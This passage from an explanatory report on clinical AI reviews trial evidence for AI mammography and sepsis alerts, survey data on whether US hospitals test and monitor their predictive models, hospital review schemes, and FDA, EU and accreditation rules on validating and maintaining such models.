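The MASAI trial has the most convincing design. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the AI helped radiologists find 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and reduced their reading work by 44%.

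An AI that helps find more cancers can still miss dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, in the trial's final results. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial aimed only to rule out an increase of more than 20%. It narrowly did so, as the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

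The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers may therefore have been slow-growing ones that would have been found at the next screening or would never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The result also applies to only one version of the software. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version MASAI used, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Mammograms with the top score go to two radiologists, so even an update that looks like an improvement may change the radiologists' workload and which images a second radiologist reads.

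The evidence for the sepsis systems is weaker. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments in San Diego. It estimated that the COMPOSER alert reduced the death rate by 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths in five months. But the actual rate fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical forecast that the rate would have risen to 11.4% without the alert. The forecast accounted for the season, COVID-19 and how ill patients were, but nobody can observe what the rate would have been without the alert.

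The death rate fell significantly at only one of the two sites. The average number of patients counted as having sepsis each day rose by about 11% after launch. As in Cull and others' study of Epic's alert, the death rate may therefore have fallen partly because doctors were diagnosing milder cases. But patients were about equally ill in both periods, which counts against this explanation, and the December launch may account for some of the increase in sepsis cases.

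The TREWS study covered 6,877 patients and compared those whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly with those whose alerts they confirmed late. It therefore didn't measure the effect of installing the system. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* explains that a late response may be a sign that the care team is overwhelmed, which could harm patients with or without an alert.

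CONCERN's 35.6% effect is large for an early-warning system, and Amusa and colleagues note that other improvement projects at the same hospitals may have contributed to it. Given this result and the trial that found no change on the wards, the average benefit of such systems is uncertain.

Published trials probably also give too favourable a picture. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found positive main results in 70 of 86 trials. Most took place at a single centre and measured diagnostic performance instead of patients' health. Trials are also rare among tools on the market. Only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

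### What the successful teams did differently

The San Diego team spent about six months preparing for launch. It surveyed nurses about their needs, and doctors reviewed the hidden alerts in real time to help the developers improve the alerts' timing. COMPOSER can label a case "indeterminate" when the patient's data look unlike its training data, which reduces false alarms. The alerts went to nurses, who open patients' charts more often than emergency doctors do, and each nurse received an average of only 1.65 a month. Nurses closed 5.9% of alerts without responding, and in more than half of cases they chose to notify a doctor immediately.

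The alert at Duke used a simple score instead of machine learning and appeared 175,357 times in a year, sometimes more than 100 times a day for one patient. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts.

MASAI avoided interruptions because its AI supported radiologists in their existing work of reading mammograms instead of adding alerts. In both MASAI and COMPOSER, the developers had decided who would act on the output and how. This is a plausible reason for their success, but no trial has compared the same model with and without these preparations. The San Diego team behind COMPOSER also had years of institutional support, which other hospitals may lack.

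### Can a small hospital afford this?

A full set of tests may be too slow and expensive for a small hospital. Deng and colleagues note that silent trials and studies on patients take far more coordination than tests on stored data. The hospital has to connect the model to its live systems, obtain approvals and keep everything running. A hospital with 5,000 suitable patients a year would need two years to see 100 cases of a condition that affects 1% of them. By then the vendor might have replaced the model. I found no published figures for what such testing costs a small hospital.

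The objection is strong against asking every hospital to run its own randomised trial, but much weaker against the earlier checks. Writing down the decision and asking when each input becomes available takes staff time but no new software. Running the kidney model silently for a few days would have exposed its fault. Small hospitals can also use only tools that have already done well in trials elsewhere, and focus on checking that the data feed, calibration and staffing are adequate.

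*AI as an intervention* similarly recommends using silent trials and analyses of past data to choose which tools are worth an expensive trial. Several small hospitals could then run that trial together, each supplying some of the patients and starting on a randomly chosen date. They would need to use the same version of the tool and the same definition of the outcome. Pooling their data gives a better estimate of the average effect, but each hospital still has to check its own data feed because the average can hide a fault at one site.

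A useful system can also start outside a large teaching hospital. TREWS ran throughout a 285-bed non-teaching community hospital, where it replaced an older pop-up alert, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. But researchers from Johns Hopkins were closely involved, so this example doesn't show that a smaller hospital could test such a system without outside help.

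## Who is responsible for checking, and do they do it?

If a hospital doesn't test a model itself, it relies on someone else having found the model's faults. Six kinds of organisation might find them, but none can see everything.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, label and code | Live data and staff responses at each customer |
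| Record-system vendor | Data feeds and alerts at many hospitals | Why clinicians followed or ignored an alert |
| Hospital | Its own patients, equipment and staff | How an outside developer built the model |
| Accreditor | Policies and records that inspectors ask for | Errors that the hospital never measured |
| Device regulator | Test results that a manufacturer submits | Software outside its remit, and performance at each hospital |
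| Insurer | Bills and legal claims | The scores and alerts behind a decision |

If an alert fails to appear and doctors catch a patient's sepsis late, an insurer may pay for the care, but the bill won't show the missing alert.

The company that develops a model is often also the hospital's record-system vendor. ASTP/ONC, the federal office behind the US disclosure rule, found that 80% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had models from their record-system vendor, 52% had models from other companies, and 50% had built some themselves.

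### How many hospitals test their models?

The best figures come from an American Hospital Association survey that first covered predictive AI in 2023. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 2,425 hospitals. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* that about 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on local data and 44% for bias, such as a higher rate of false alerts in one racial group.

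Testing was more common in hospitals that had built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a multi-hospital system. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons the researchers gave for hospitals skipping tests, including cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that tests aren't required. Hospitals tested models for billing and outpatient follow-up less often than models for inpatients. The researchers suspect that staff wrongly regard administrative tools as low-risk, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

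Most hospitals probably do check at least some of their models for bias, despite the 44% figure. ASTP/ONC analysed the same survey and separated hospitals that had tested all or most of their models from those that had tested only some.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
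| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Evaluated or monitored all or most models after launch | not asked | 58% |
| Evaluated or monitored at least a few after launch | not asked | 79% |

Nong and colleagues' 61% and 44% are close to the 2023 figures for "all or most", so they probably counted only the hospitals in that category. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which used the next year's survey, explicitly counted hospitals this way.

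Nong told the Association of Health Care Journalists that the team wanted to know whether the gap between rich and poor hospitals was growing. According to federal figures, the gap grew between 2023 and 2024, at least between independent hospitals and those in larger systems.

| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
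| Rural hospitals | 57% | 60% |
| Urban hospitals | 65% | 75% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 69% | 80% |
| Customers of other record vendors | 53% | 52% |

Only about 170 of the independent hospitals that answered in 2024 used predictive AI, so their small decline could be due to chance. The wording of the question may also explain part of the gap. It covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could count a test that its parent system had run on patients at a large teaching hospital. Such a test might miss a fault in the small hospital's own data feed.

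The survey has other weaknesses. It didn't ask what a test involved or what the hospital did if a model failed. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and their answers were self-reported. The respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's software, usually the chief information officer, but 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias.

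In August 2026, a much smaller survey led to reports that health systems were adopting AI without the means to test it. *Validation and Trust* (2026), which the Pittsburgh hospital group UPMC produced with the research firm KLAS, found that 44% of organisations had a dedicated platform or environment for testing AI. But 92% said they tested outside products before using them, with methods that ranged from formal protocols to small pilots and informal checks. The figures do not show how much of this testing would catch a bad model.

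The survey had 27 respondents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UPMC, KLAS Research study examines AI adoption trends, governance barriers*. The 44% therefore represents 11 or 12 organisations. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from under 30% to over 60%. UPMC also uses the announcement to promote Ahavi, its own platform for testing AI.

### Why monitoring goes undone

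For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on medical AI. The interviewees were ten clinical informaticists (who manage clinical data and software), five legal or ethics experts, three computer scientists and three clinicians. Nearly all knew that models get worse over time, and most could describe a failure. But people had usually discovered these failures by chance, and the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining models after launch, even at large academic hospitals.

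One interviewee had worked at an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. The error was found only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The fault was not in an AI model, but any model that used those results would have been wrong too.

These accounts seem to conflict with the 79% of hospitals that reported evaluating or monitoring at least a few models after launch, but "monitoring" may mean very little. A chief medical informatics officer told Owens and colleagues that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and then began checking once a year. A hospital that did this could truthfully report that it monitored its models. But two of the four systems that Kopanitsa followed were clearly less well calibrated within six months, so an annual check could come too late.

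The interviewees disagreed more about who should monitor models than about whether anyone should. One machine-learning researcher thought it was not a researcher's role to make sure deployment went well. Another interviewee said hospital IT departments were "too busy keeping the lights on". Clinicians often lack the time and technical knowledge, and each sees too few patients to spot a pattern. One informaticist explained that if a tool works badly for middle-aged Muslim women, several nurses might each notice a single case over a year and dismiss it as a one-off. Academic hospitals also train junior engineers who then leave for better-paid jobs, taking their knowledge of the model with them.

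Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum. They argue that it is partly strategic, because institutions are not always liable for harm they didn't know about and so benefit from not looking. The interviews better support a milder claim, that monitoring could go undone without anyone wanting to avoid the results. People described pressure to adopt AI quickly, a fear of being "left behind" and too few staff. The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts. All the interviewees did some academic research, so the study provides little evidence about small community hospitals, where monitoring is probably weaker still.

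On paper, most hospitals that use predictive AI have made someone accountable for evaluating it. ASTP/ONC found that only 3% had none of the listed people or committees accountable, while 74% had more than one. Two-thirds had a committee or task force for predictive models. The office compares this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a bank's models. That works if each has a different job, but if they all have the same one, each may assume that another has done it. A computer scientist told Owens and colleagues that one reason to gather a broad team was that, after a mistake, "you can all share the blame together".

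The interviewees suggested several ways to make the work someone's job. One wanted the equivalent of a car's service manual, with checks for data shift and performance at fixed intervals, such as every three months. Another proposed a new, well-paid post for maintaining models.

The most developed proposal copies the rules for hospital laboratories. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a laboratory must check an approved test locally before relying on it, even if the test has worked well elsewhere. It must also appoint a director responsible for these checks and undergo inspections. An AI director would have the same responsibility for models. The inspections matter as much as the appointment, because a director whom nobody inspects could easily put off the checks for more urgent work.

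### Review inside a hospital

Some health systems review each tool before they adopt it. University Hospitals in Cleveland is refining a process that matches the depth of review to the risk, according to *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026* (Becker's Hospital Review). Two academic centres have published more detailed schemes.

In 2024, Stanford Health Care described its review scheme, called FURM (fair, useful and reliable models). Reviewers look for conflicts between the values of the people affected, estimate costs and check whether the hospital's systems can run the tool. They also simulate the tool's benefit, accounting for how many patients staff have time to help, a limit that standard documents such as model cards leave out. The review ends with a plan for launch and monitoring.

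Under Duke's scheme, ABCDS Oversight (for "algorithm-based clinical decision support"), a committee decides whether a model may move from development to a silent trial, then to a limited test in patient care, and finally to general use. Developers must show results from each stage before the model can move to the next, so a model that fails on live data should never reach a clinician.

Little evidence exists on how well hospital review processes stop bad projects. Of the first six tools that Stanford reported reviewing, two went on to planning and implementation. Review therefore doesn't lead automatically to a launch, but these figures don't show whether the other four tools would have failed or done harm. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar hospitals with and without a review process, or follow some of the rejected tools elsewhere.

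Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, reviewed a scheduling tool that predicted which patients would miss an appointment and booked a second patient into the same slot. The tool's inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The review found that if both patients turned up, each would get less of the clinician's time, and that those predicted to miss appointments were the most likely to lose out. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that, instead of double-booking, the health system offered these patients flexible times, video appointments and help with transport or childcare.

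The same prediction can therefore support a harmful action or a helpful one. Testing the tool's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, and because the tool was administrative, many hospitals might not have tested it at all.

Nebraska Medicine piloted an AI tool for its cancer registry, a database of patients' diagnoses and treatment, but shelved it after accuracy levelled off near 80% (Bruce, 2026, *The pilot we killed*). Whether 80% is good enough depends on what the figure measures and who corrects the errors. If it means that four out of five entries are right, and if errors were independent, only about 11% of records with ten entries would be entirely correct. Staff would then have to check almost every record, and the tool might save them little work. Stopping a pilot at that point is much less disruptive than finding the errors years later in studies that used the registry.

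Hospitals also drop tools for reasons unrelated to testing. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* describes a one-hospital system that gave up isolated pilots that were unproven in real clinical work or likely to duplicate products Epic was planning. MUSC Health in South Carolina was about to use a small vendor's tool for denied insurance claims but switched to Epic's version when that came out sooner. A count of abandoned projects would include both decisions, although neither shows that a reviewer caught a bad model.

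Committees cannot review AI tools they don't know about. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) covers a survey in which nearly three-quarters of healthcare organisations at least sometimes deployed AI without that approval. Imprivata, the company behind the survey, sells security software, and a tool without IT approval may still have had a clinical review. Individual use is also widespread. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 doctors in which 81% used AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023. A doctor who pastes notes into a public chatbot bypasses committee review.

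### What the law and accreditors require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
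- It supports or advises health professionals rather than patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A model that reads X-rays is therefore a device, while a program that matches a patient's record to a published guideline usually isn't. Risk scores are harder to classify. A nurse who sees a sepsis score of 9 can't easily review its basis, which is a reason to treat the software as a device. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance and interpreted some of the conditions less strictly. Owens and colleagues note that the agency has limited jurisdiction over much of medical AI and has struggled to oversee most of the models health systems use.

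Authorisation doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested a device on patients like a given hospital's. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI tools for eye images that regulators had approved. The studies evaluating those tools reported patients' ages in 52% of cases, their sex in 51% and their ethnicity in 21%. Where these details are missing, a hospital can't compare its own patients with the test group.

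Device rules can also discourage repairs, because a manufacturer may need a new review before it makes a significant change to a model. Since a 2022 change in the law, the FDA has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can retrain the model within those limits without another application. This removes a legal obstacle, but someone still has to maintain the model, and Ong and colleagues think academic researchers neglect this work because they expect grants and leading journals to favour new models over the upkeep of old ones.

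Accreditation could reach software that the FDA doesn't regulate. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. They recommend that hospitals set up formal oversight, assess risks and bias, monitor quality after launch, train staff and report safety events confidentially. These steps address much of what Owens and colleagues found missing. But the guidance is voluntary, so the hospitals most likely to follow it are probably those that already have a committee and people to staff it.

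The European Union's AI Act adds to the EU's existing law on medical devices. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs certification by an outside body. Manufacturers must meet requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight, and hospitals must monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2, 2028 at the latest, and the postponement may since have become law.

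### Reporting errors after launch

ECRI, a US nonprofit that has collected reports of faulty medical technology since 1972, has expanded its reporting network to cover AI. Clinicians and hospitals can report an error or near miss for free and in confidence. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a risk, they warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. These warnings can protect patients at other hospitals, which a hospital's own monitoring can't do.

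ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety or risk. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey doesn't show how often AI makes mistakes, because nobody counted how many outputs these people or their colleagues had seen.

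A reporting network tends to capture errors that are easy to see, as do the incident lists that journalists compile. A doctor may report an invented allergy in a draft note, but hospitals can find alerts that a model failed to raise only by comparing predictions with outcomes, so reporting can't replace monitoring.

### Certify a model once, or test it everywhere?

Some people want independent laboratories or a regulator to certify models for all hospitals. The survey results strongly support this, because if fewer than half of independent hospitals test most of their models, making each hospital responsible for testing leaves many patients unprotected. A central laboratory could gather enough data to measure performance in small groups of patients, which a rural hospital could not do alone. It could also demand to see the training data and label, and it would save hundreds of hospitals from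 repeating the same work.

Supporters of local testing reply that a certificate can't cover the conditions in which a hospital uses the model. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites Epic's sepsis model, which did much worse in an outside test than in the company's own. Nong makes a similar point about models that hospitals buy "off the shelf", which may have been developed with very different patients in mind.

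Equipment can also cause errors. Ong and colleagues exported the same eye scan in three file formats and ran a model that outlines the layers of the eye. The model traced the layers correctly in one format but made errors in the other two. They also describe an upgrade to image-management software that changed the resolution of exported scans and the model's results. A certificate issued before the upgrade would have remained valid even though it no longer described how the model performed at that clinic.

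The two kinds of test find different faults, so both are needed. A central body is better placed to check whether the label matches the claim, whether the test results depend on leakage and how the model performs across many hospitals. Only the hospital can check its own data feed, the model's calibration on its patients and whether anyone has time to answer the alerts. Hospital laboratories already combine the two, since an approved blood test still needs a local check.

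The local part of the checking is hard to pay for. Nong has suggested technical help modelled on the regional centres that the federal government once set up to help medical facilities install electronic records. Staff at such a centre could run the local checks for dozens of small hospitals and would see faults that recur across them. If a rule like CLIA's required every hospital to name someone answerable for its models, a hospital without such help would have to share a director with its neighbours or switch the models off, which may be the right result for a model that nobody can check.
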